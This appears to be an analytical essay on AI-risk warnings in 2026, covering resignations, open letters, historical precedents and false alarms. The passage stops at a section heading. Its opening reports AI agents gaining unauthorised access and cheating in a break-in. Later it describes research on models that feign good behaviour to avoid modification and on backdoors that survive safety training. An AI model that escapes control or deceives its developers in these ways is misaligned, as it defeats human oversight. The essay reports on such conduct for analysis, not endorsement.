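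It was debatable whether even this incident was a warning sign. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, said in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026) that the agent had "not gone rogue". In his view, it did what OpenAI had asked, and cheated. The incident was also less new than it appeared. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while". In April, Anthropic had disclosed that an internal version of Mythos had gained unauthorised access, which the company discovered when the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park.

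No law required OpenAI to reveal that its models were behind the attack. California and New York require companies to report a critical safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced similar break-outs about a week apart.

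On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They say that companies may be close to automating AI research and that there is a real risk of progress outpacing people's ability to understand or control the results. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses how little they ask for. They want the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, in case the world ever needs them, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

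A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to the software developer Simon Willison, there were 1,324 by early August. The signatories were still a small minority of the companies' staff. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes a rough count from the first evening that put the share who had signed at about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

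Soares complained that the statement was "softpedaling". Its reference to time to "address emerging risks" could mean fixing leaky test environments or preventing machines from replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but thought this was the right choice, because many people would not have signed anything blunter. However, strangers rarely want to repeat a sentence written to be acceptable to a thousand colleagues. Even so, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) was already describing the momentum for a slowdown as a "historic tipping point" on 30 July.

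OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Bensinger and Seetharaman (2026), in *Ten days that changed the course of AI*, report that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, greeted journalists with "Welcome to the AGI era". Moments earlier, the company had admitted that it was finding its systems harder to control and monitor, but it still released Astra. The next day, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies in a letter (New York State Assembly, 2026) to agree on a way to pace development. Two days later, Pachocki published an essay saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

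On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake.

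Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes him saying that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account, and Benton later quit. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell".

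On 12 September Amodei published an essay of nearly 4,000 words calling for slower AI development. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Bensinger and Seetharaman reported that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also called for a slowdown. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that OpenAI would delay selling its shares to the public.

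President Trump dismissed the alarm as a "hoax". He wrote that there was "a sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China would benefit from a slowdown. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said on the day of Coxon's resignation that the US could not pause because the Chinese would not. So industry leaders may have had their risk awareness moment, but the White House, whose help they needed for an international agreement, had not. As Yudkowsky had also predicted, there was still no agreement that anything was wrong, even though the people who built the machines said they were close to losing control.

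### Three resignations compared

Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post with two earlier ones. The comparison looks like a natural experiment on what makes a warning spread. The figures for Coxon come from Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Fortune (2026).

| Who left | When | Views | Time since the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million | not stated |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million | 48 hours |
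| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | over 115 million | 1 day |
| | | over 150 million | 2 days |

After two days, Coxon's post had about 150 times as many views as Sharma's. Lichtenberg overstates the reach by writing of "over 100 million accounts", since these are views and not people, but there would still be a gap however the audience was counted.

Seniority can't explain the difference, because Leike and Sharma had each led a safety team and Coxon had not. But the messages were less alike than they first appear. Leike complained that at OpenAI safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sharma wrote that the world was in peril, but from "a whole series of interconnected crises", as quoted in armageddonprose's *Anthropic 'Head of the Safeguards Research Team' Resigns*. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which is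 easy to understand and repeat.

Comparing Coxon's own two warnings may be more informative. He signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day, as did Hubinger. In July he was one of more than a thousand signatories, and six weeks later he was the most famous AI researcher in the world. When he signed, OpenAI had already disclosed the Hugging Face incident and people were already angry about data centres, so neither can explain by itself why his warning spread in September and not in July. By September, OpenAI had launched Astra, and Coxon had given a much blunter warning in his own name while giving up his job.

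### What made the difference?

The launch of Astra probably helped Coxon's warning spread. OpenAI had just said that the age of AGI had begun, and on the day Coxon resigned it announced that an unreleased model had proved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A warning about superintelligence sounds less far-fetched in such a week. But the launch can't have been enough, because Pachocki's essay also came after it. He was far more senior than Coxon and said that the companies could not safely continue at this speed for much longer, yet Bensinger and Seetharaman date the turning point to Coxon's resignation, two days later.

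The incidents made the danger easier to picture. Leike and Sharma could warn only about what might go wrong, but by September people could name a time when an AI company had lost control of its models. This supports Herd, who expected people to react differently once they saw an AI pursue a goal by itself. The seven weeks between OpenAI's disclosure and Coxon's post don't fit his comparison with COVID very well. The incidents seem to have made people more receptive to a later warning, but did not start a public panic themselves.

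Coxon is an insider who gave up shares in Anthropic to give his opinion. He told Axios that he left two months before any of them would have become his, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. That makes his sincerity easier to believe, at a time when many people suspect that companies exaggerate the danger to sell their products. But it can't explain why his post spread, since the post already had more than 115 million views when Axios reported that he had given up the shares.

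Support from Coxon's colleagues is a more likely explanation. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, notes that former employees had made similar claims before, and he found it more shocking that Hubinger agreed. In the smoke experiment, students hardly ever acted when the two people beside them looked calm. Coxon's colleagues, some of whom still worked at the company, said they shared his concern. Hubinger had already published estimates of the chance of catastrophe, but now millions of people knew his view and knew that others did too. It is hard to say how much his colleagues' support helped the warning spread, since they may have spoken up partly because so many people were already reading the post.

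Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger about data centres. Several opinion trackers found that a majority of Americans turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. There was no such anger when Hinton left Google in 2023, and he had to rely on the argument alone.

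This explains well why politicians reacted so quickly. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed data centres, had moved to pause or restrict them over the summer, so by September either party could safely criticise the industry. It explains less well why the post spread. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and got a million views, while the 2023 extinction statement made news around the world before most people had an opinion on data centres. People furious about their electricity bills don't necessarily believe that AI will kill everyone, although they may be more willing to share a damning story about an industry they already dislike.

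Chance may matter more than any of these. Suppose a post begins with 100,000 views, and each view leads on average to *R* further views because some people share it. If *R* is less than 1, the sharing eventually dies out, and the total is

total views = 100,000 / (1 − *R*)

| Further views per view (*R*) | Total views |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 million |
| 0.98 | 5 million |
| 0.999 | 100 million |

These totals are close to the figures for Sharma, Leike and Coxon. The starting figure is invented, and the reach of real posts also depends on algorithms and on which famous accounts share them. But the table shows that if people are just 11% more inclined to pass a post on, it can reach a hundred times as many readers. A new product, a recent incident, a blunt sentence, a resentful audience or somebody with many followers who happened to be online that morning could each have added a few per cent.

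Three posts are too few to show how much each factor contributed. Asking about Coxon also introduces bias, since people are looking for explanations only because his post spread. If Sharma's had spread instead, his seniority and the turn against data centres that same month would now seem like obvious reasons.

However many people shared the post, it was the testimony of one departing researcher, backed by a few colleagues. It is strong evidence that some people building these systems are sincerely afraid, but weaker evidence that they are right, because most of their reasons had been public for years and other well-informed people had found them unconvincing.

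The post also changed public opinion less dramatically than Herd had imagined. In polls taken that month, concern about AI was only slightly higher than before. Many readers of Coxon's warning were presumably worried already, and he had given them little to do about it. A reporter who covers AI every day complained in Fortune that posts like his leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next".

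## What can attention achieve before a danger arrives?

Some experts have left a danger alone because they didn't know what to do about it. In February 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng granted that Mars may one day be so crowded and polluted that people die there, and that some AI may turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. But he said this was so far away "that I don't know how to productively work on that". He was more worried about machines taking people's jobs.

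Stuart Russell argued in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. Russell also thought it was wrong to compare worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because nobody was trying to move billions of people there, while people were already putting huge resources into more capable AI. He compared this to moving the human race to Mars with no plan for what to breathe on arrival.

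Ng's remark contains two claims, that the danger is centuries away and that nobody can do anything useful about it yet. Russell's asteroid comparison is a good answer to the first, which is also less plausible now that some forecasters expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. The comparison is a weaker answer to the second, because engineers know roughly what it would take to push an asteroid aside, but in 2015 nobody knew how advanced AI would work. An eighteenth-century inventor would have had a similar problem trying to build breathing equipment for Mars without knowing what the air there was made of.

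### When waiting for a sign is too late

Suppose preparing for a danger takes five years, and a clear sign of it appears two years before it arrives. Anyone who waits for the sign will finish preparing three years too late, however unlikely the danger was. Low odds may be a reason never to prepare, but they don't justify planning to start when the sign appears.

Whether to start early depends on what the work costs and how much good it does. Suppose early work costs 1 unit, and the danger would do 100 units of damage if nobody had prepared. There is a 5% chance that it comes before work begun later could finish, and in that case the early work would reduce the damage by 30%:

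expected gain = 5% × 100 × 30% = 1.5

Spending 1 therefore saves 1.5 on average, although 19 times out of 20 people could safely have waited. People who look back on the early work will usually think it was a waste.

With these costs, early work is worthwhile only if the chance multiplied by the reduction is more than 1%. Nobody can measure either number for advanced AI, and a person who puts a high enough figure on the damage can justify almost any project. The reduction needs the most scrutiny because Ng's second claim is about it. If nobody knows how to do anything useful, the reduction is 0% instead of 30%, and early work achieves nothing, however terrible the danger.

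### What is worth doing early?

Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives a reason to expect disappointing results from early work. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later find that another part of AI mattered more, that laws would have helped more than research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done decades ahead has less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

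This matters a great deal in the example. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, so the table also shows the gain at that probability, with the cost of the early work still at 1.

| Chance that the danger comes before late work could finish | Expected gain if early work cuts the damage by 30% | Expected gain if it cuts the damage by 3% |
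|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 6 | 0.6 |

If the work is only a tenth as effective as people hoped, it isn't worth its cost even at the higher chance.

But Ord also gave reasons for doing some kinds of work as early as possible. If people are heading in the wrong direction, correcting course now does more good than correcting it later. Someone who learns a useful skill early has longer to use it. An hour spent persuading others to join a cause might lead to a hundred hours of their work. Finally, some research has to happen in stages, like building the floors of a skyscraper, and extra people cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this last reason, because the business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most.

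Some problems need time more than they need people, as an example from the Cold War shows. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to get rid of bombers in a way the other side could verify. Somebody eventually suggested cutting the planes in half with a huge circular saw, in view of the other side's spy planes. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says people come up with ideas like this only after thinking about a problem for quite a long time.

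In 2014 Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly building up skills, money and support, and leave most of the specific research for later. He allowed for some early research to find out whether the risk was real and to make the subject respectable enough to attract more scientists. Experts in a survey had given even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the leading researchers among them had said 2050, so there seemed to be 25 to 35 years left. If the forecasters who now say 2027 are right, anyone who followed this plan strictly has left very little time for most of the research.

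Ord's median date for transformative AI is now 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks waiting for experts to agree would be a mistake, because they probably won't agree until it is already arriving. But he also thinks people who work on AI risk give up too easily on slow projects. He once decided against writing another book because it would take about five years to have any influence. With a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book would still keep about 80% of its expected value, so timing was a much weaker objection than he had thought.

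### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described a similar problem for governments. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive.

Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they read the remedies. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer decisions they could easily reverse. A system of many small units is easier to change than one that depends on a few very large and expensive ones. AI companies have instead built a few enormous data centres and trained one kind of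 model in them.

The dilemma is also less severe for some technologies. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article reviewing some forty years of experience, finds that societies have often managed risks well without fully understanding them. Collingridge regarded nuclear power as the worst case, but the only large reactor accident in the United States, at Three Mile Island in 1979, exposed people to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. Nobody could calculate every way a reactor might fail, but there were few reactors, competent organisations ran them, and engineers had built in several layers of protection.

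The article puts AI among the hard cases because the term covers so many activities that a rule might restrict the wrong ones or be easy to evade. This is less true of the most advanced models today. A few companies train them, at great expense, in buildings that anyone can find, so in this respect they have come to resemble nuclear reactors. But nobody yet knows what would correspond to a reactor's layers of protection.

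### Szilard and nuclear secrecy

People who argue for early work on AI often cite the physicist Leo Szilard. In 1934, 11 years before the first atomic bomb, he secretly patented the nuclear chain reaction. If one neutron could set off a nuclear event that released more than one, the process would sustain itself and release enormous energy.

Szilard did not know of any such event. In Grace's 2014 *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" and says his research plan started with the wrong part of the periodic table. The British authorities kept the patent secret, as he had asked, but weren't interested enough to fund the work. Nobody discovered nuclear fission until the end of 1938.

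Szilard had been thinking about the problem for five years, so he saw at once that the crucial question was whether each fission released more than one neutron on average. He set up a small experiment, which showed that fission did produce extra neutrons, and asked other physicists not to publish on the subject. Scientists in the United States, Britain and Denmark agreed. In France, Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published a figure of 3.5 neutrons per fission (the accepted value is now about 2.5).

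*New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the conclusions of Katja Grace's study of the case. She found that Joliot-Curie's paper led several countries to start nuclear weapons programmes. Szilard's efforts probably slowed Germany's, but this may not have mattered much, because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. His letter to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed, also achieved less than most people think. Wellerstein doubts that it affected when the United States built the bomb, since the decisive push came from a British report in 1941. MIRI had an interest in finding that early warnings work, which makes these modest conclusions more believable.

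The system for checking papers before publication lasted and grew into the secrecy rules of the Manhattan Project. But its founders did not control the institution they had built. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a report on how Szilard and other scientists failed to influence decisions about the bomb. He is not convinced that only the people in charge can reliably affect such decisions, but he agrees that anyone who wants influence must understand the institutions involved.

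The comparison with AI mostly fails because Szilard wanted his own side to get the weapon first, whereas people who fear losing control of AI don't want anyone to build it until it is safe. Szilard also had to persuade only a few physicists, who could settle the main scientific question by counting neutrons. Far more people work on AI, and no comparable measurement exists for it. But in AI, as in Szilard's case, a single well-placed scientist who refuses to keep quiet can undo an agreement that everyone else has kept.

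### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a common gut bacterium to DNA from a virus that can cause cancer. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria, but a colleague worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped, so Berg stopped. A year later, a new method made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee that Berg chaired asked scientists everywhere to suspend some of these experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they all did.

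The pause ended with a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The scientists there agreed on several levels of precaution, depending on an experiment's risk, and on a few experiments that nobody should do yet. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American biology, made the resulting guidelines a condition of its grants, and private companies followed them voluntarily.

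Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, examined whether the scientists at Asilomar were preparing for a danger at least 15 years away, and found almost no sign that they were. They were worried about experiments they could already do, and David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that they spent little time on dangers even five years off. Asilomar is therefore evidence that scientists can pause when a danger seems close, but we can learn very little from it about the decades of preparation that Ord had in mind.

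The danger also turned out to be almost non-existent. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, write that the fears seem to have been "greatly overstated", and that the guidelines were loosened as biologists learned more. The pause may still have been justified, since even a small chance of a terrible epidemic can be reason enough to delay research for some months. Laboratories also became safer, at a time when many newcomers to the field had never learned to handle microbes. But because there was so little danger, nobody found out whether the precautions would have worked.

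Grace gives an example of how precautions can fail to prevent a disaster. Suppose an organism escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance. If the organism causes stomach aches, there will be half as many, but if it destroys civilisation, the disaster will just come about a month later. Similarly, halving the number of ordinary chatbot errors halves the harm they do, but halving the rate at which some future AI system escapes permanently only postpones the disaster, unless people use the extra time to find better protection.

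Asilomar had advantages that AI lacks. Many of the most respected people in the field led the effort, and a public body could refuse to fund careless work. AI companies raise their own money and sell what they make, so they would lose customers as well as time if they paused. Some biologists also resented being slowed down. At an earlier meeting in 1973, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale warned that precautions would slow work on cancer and that "it behooves us to accept some risk". People who want faster AI development now make a similar argument about the diseases it might cure.

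### Asteroid surveys

The search for dangerous asteroids is the best example of people acting on a danger long before it arrives. By the 1980s there was good evidence that an impact had wiped out most dinosaurs about 66 million years ago, and in 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years. It reached that goal slightly late, in about 2010. None of the large asteroids it has found poses a significant threat in the next hundred years.

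The surveys tracked the orbits of large asteroids and showed that most of the risk people had feared from them did not exist. They have not prevented an impact, and so far they haven't needed to. They also make it much more likely that we would get a longer warning than the two years in the earlier example. In 2022 NASA tested a defence by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid, which shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. But 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* points out that no known method would deflect an asteroid big enough to cause human extinction, so for asteroids of that size the benefit so far has come from the surveys.

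Nobody can survey future AI systems the way astronomers survey asteroids. An asteroid exists decades before it arrives and follows known laws of motion, and watching it does not change its course. Advanced AI does not exist yet, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. People can also make money by bringing advanced AI closer, which is not true of an asteroid. As with asteroids, though, measuring the danger from AI can be worth paying for even before anyone knows how to stop it, because the results may show that there is less to fear.

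### Did early AI safety research help?

Early attention to AI risk has had one clear success. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, published a way to train a system on human preferences. They wanted to avoid the badly chosen goals that Wiener had warned about. A person watched pairs of short video clips of the system's behavior and picked the better one, so nobody had to write down a goal. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions were used to reward the system. After about 900 choices, a simulated robot could do a backflip, which is hard to define in code.

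Five years later, OpenAI used the same basic method to train ChatGPT, with people ranking written answers instead of backflips. A method developed partly for safety, on toy robots and old video games, had become a standard way to make chatbots do what users want. This is good evidence against Ng's claim that nobody could do anything useful at the time.

It is weaker evidence that early work makes advanced AI safe. Companies needed chatbots that followed instructions, so they would probably have found something similar before long. Ord said this is one way early work can be wasted. The method also depends on people being able to tell which answer is better, which Leike and Hubinger expect to become much harder.

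The record of more abstract research is worse. For years, MIRI studied idealised agents. It asked, for example, how a perfectly rational machine should make decisions when other machines can predict them, or how it should treat mathematical statements it has not yet proved. Critics say that alignment is a machine learning problem and that theories with so little connection to real systems will not solve it. LLMs do not work like the agents in these theories. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of its technical research.

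Defenders reply that the theories were never meant as instructions for training a particular model. They compare the theories to the physics people had to understand before they could aim a rocket at the Moon. They can add that LLMs may not be the last paradigm, in which case a theory that applies to any capable agent could remain useful for longer than research on chatbots.

There is one good example of theorists describing a possible danger several years before experimenters had models in which they could test for it. In 2019 Hubinger and four colleagues published a theoretical paper on systems that develop goals of their own during training. They argued that such a system might behave well only so that its developers would not change it. In 2024 Hubinger led a team that deliberately trained hidden bad behaviour into language models and found that standard safety training often failed to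 remove it.

But that paper was about what training does to a neural network, so it was already closer to real systems than most work on ideal agents. The defenders can say only that the rest of the abstract research may prove useful one day. That could be true, but a funder choosing between projects can reasonably give more weight to ideas that researchers can test. The record is also a small sample, since as late as 2023 perhaps 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety, compared with roughly 100,000 machine-learning researchers.

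### What early policy had made possible by 2026

Early attention to policy may have helped most by producing people who knew the subject. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". According to Ord, the field now has hundreds of specialists, and governments are competing for them. Ord is sympathetic to the field, but this is the kind of growth he had recommended in 2014.

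Britain set up its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in November 2023, when chatbots could do little serious damage. By 2026 the institute had the staff and access to run simulated sabotage tests on leading models. A government that waited for the break-outs of summer 2026 before hiring anyone would have had no staff ready to respond.

Laws took longer. In February 2024, a California state senator introduced a bill that would have required AI developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it that September. A narrower transparency law, which also protects whistleblowers, passed in 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It therefore took almost two years from the first bill to put in place a law that mostly requires developers to disclose information. If a clear warning comes only two years before the danger, a legislature that waits for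 it may have time to pass a law like this one but nothing stronger.

Several companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, so the law mainly prevents them from quietly stopping. Outsiders can now compare what a company does with what it promised, and an employee who sees a broken promise has some legal protection. The law also gives legislators a starting point for further rules, and Amodei built on it in June 2026 when he asked for compulsory testing.

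The law's limits became obvious within months, when the harm from the Hugging Face break-in fell far below the reporting threshold. This is a small example of Collingridge's dilemma, because lawmakers had to describe the warning signs before anyone had seen one. The problem is fairly easy to fix here, since a legislature can lower the threshold.

Other early policies are harder to reverse. In 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, which may preserve an American lead if transformative AI comes soon. Ord points out that if it comes in 2035, China will have had 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry, and may even have overtaken the West. He says the White House considered this danger when it drafted the rules, but was thinking of shorter timelines. If those timelines turn out to be wrong, lifting the restrictions will not undo the growth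 of China's chip industry.

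## Can early alarm distract, discredit itself or speed up the race?

Warnings, like policies, can backfire. People who hear about a future catastrophe may neglect the harm AI is doing now, or stop listening when the catastrophe doesn't come. A warning about a powerful machine can also help a company sell it or inspire someone to build it.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

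*Big bang, low bar* recounts that in June 2023 Nature's editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called for serious discussion of "actual risks" and action to contain them. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected more sharply in September 2026. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, she complained that people were discussing existential risk again while armies were already using AI systems to kill. She thinks AI companies are more comfortable talking about unproven threats than about surveillance, warfare or the environmental cost of data centres.

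The objection is plausible because attention is limited. A minister who spends the morning on superintelligence can't spend it on faked pornography or biased hiring software.

The best test of whether this happens to ordinary people is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to human survival. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, to keep the quality of the writing similar across groups. Everyone then rated various risks.

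The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential risk differed from those of the control group. Differences marked "unclear" could be due to chance, once we allow for the number of tests Hoes and Gilardi ran.

| What people rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe, 1–5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
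| AI's capability to cause present harms, 1–5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 (unclear) |
| Likelihood of present harms within ten years, 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |
| Impact of present harms if they occur, 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 (unclear) | +0.11 (unclear) |

Reading about extinction made people take extinction somewhat more seriously and, if anything, also made them think AI more capable of present harms. The only sign of distraction was the 0.42-point fall in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. Every group in Study 3 thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

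These results count against the idea that worrying about one danger makes a person worry less about another. But participants rated each risk separately, so they could rate both highly, whereas an editor has limited space on the front page. They also answered straight after reading, and none of them was deciding how to spend a research budget.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also says that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible. One could check this by comparing what legislatures debated and what funders paid for before and after 2023.

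There is some reason to doubt that the effect on institutions was large. About 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2023, too few to use up much of the field's money or talent. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation. It still accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. Other governments may not have kept the same balance, and Shoker may be right about what companies prefer to discuss.

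### What happens when warnings don't come true?

Aesop's shepherd boy raised so many false alarms that nobody came when a wolf appeared. Meteorologists have good reason to worry that people will ignore their warnings too, since about three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, which covers 1986 to 2004, found that tornadoes killed more people in places where false alarms were more common. A false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher (roughly the difference between an average area and a fairly bad one) was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths, after allowing for other differences.

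Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and compared their answers with each county's record of false tornado alarms. The actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action, but people who believed false alarms were common were more likely to say they had. By contrast, *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* reports that a county's record did not affect how common people thought false alarms were but did predict how they behaved.

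Places with many false alarms also differ from others in other ways, so experiments are more informative. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024), people in Britain played ten rounds of a game, each time seeing a forecast and deciding how much to pay for protection against extreme weather. For some players, chosen at random, about 48% of the first nine rounds ended in a false alarm, compared with 13% for players with accurate forecasts. Those who had seen more false alarms paid less for protection after a warning. But this effect was small compared with that of the probability in the forecast, which players still took into account.

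LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked people to decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that nine extra false alarms made them moderately less likely to follow the advice. Making false alarms slightly rarer than usual did not significantly increase compliance, but telling people the probability of frost did, and it also improved their decisions.

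False alarms probably reduce trust somewhat, but much less than Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests, and people keep more trust in warnings when they know the odds behind them. Failing to warn can be worse. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that people later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière justified, although the expected eruption never came, whereas the lack of a warning at Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019 caused lasting anger.

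A successful precaution can also look like a false alarm. *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (Eaves, Dyer and Renwick, 2026) describes how hundreds of people in Wellington left their homes before a huge swell that did little damage, and critics asked whether officials had overreacted. It recommends that officials explain publicly afterwards what they knew and why they acted. AI companies could do the same after they hold back a model.

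The comparison with AI has a limit. People in tornado country know that some warnings come true because they have seen the wreckage. But people can't learn from experience how often warnings of human extinction are right, because they can only have lived through the ones that didn't come true.

### GPT-2, the model that OpenAI held back

The best-known false alarm in AI came in February 2019, when OpenAI presented GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model could continue a piece of text in passable prose for a page or more. OpenAI released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce abuse and spam in bulk.

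Many researchers thought this was a publicity stunt. EFF, a digital-rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI was right to hold the model back, but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing up its claims. Oren Etzioni, who ran another AI institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model after nine months. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", according to its *GPT-2 1.5B release*. Researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI knew of none who had. It added that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

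In its original announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and admitted that others could build the same thing. People remember the announcement for the phrase "too dangerous to release", which it doesn't contain. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, later told MIT Technology Review that people who one day had to handle really dangerous research would need examples to learn from, and that somebody had to create them.

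That defence looks better now than it did in 2019. In April 2026, when staged release was already a familiar idea, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* points out that this time there was real evidence, since the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers.

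But the GPT-2 episode also gave sceptics a precedent to use against Mythos. In June, just over a week after confidentially filing to go public, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Fable 5, on general sale (Fortune, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026). Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, accused Anthropic of playing the media "like a fiddle" and reminded readers of GPT-2. He has a point about companies announcing that a model is alarming and then selling it. However, Anthropic had added safeguards to the version on sale and still restricted access to the one without them, so the release doesn't show that the original warning was false.

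### Why an alarm about a product is easier to discredit

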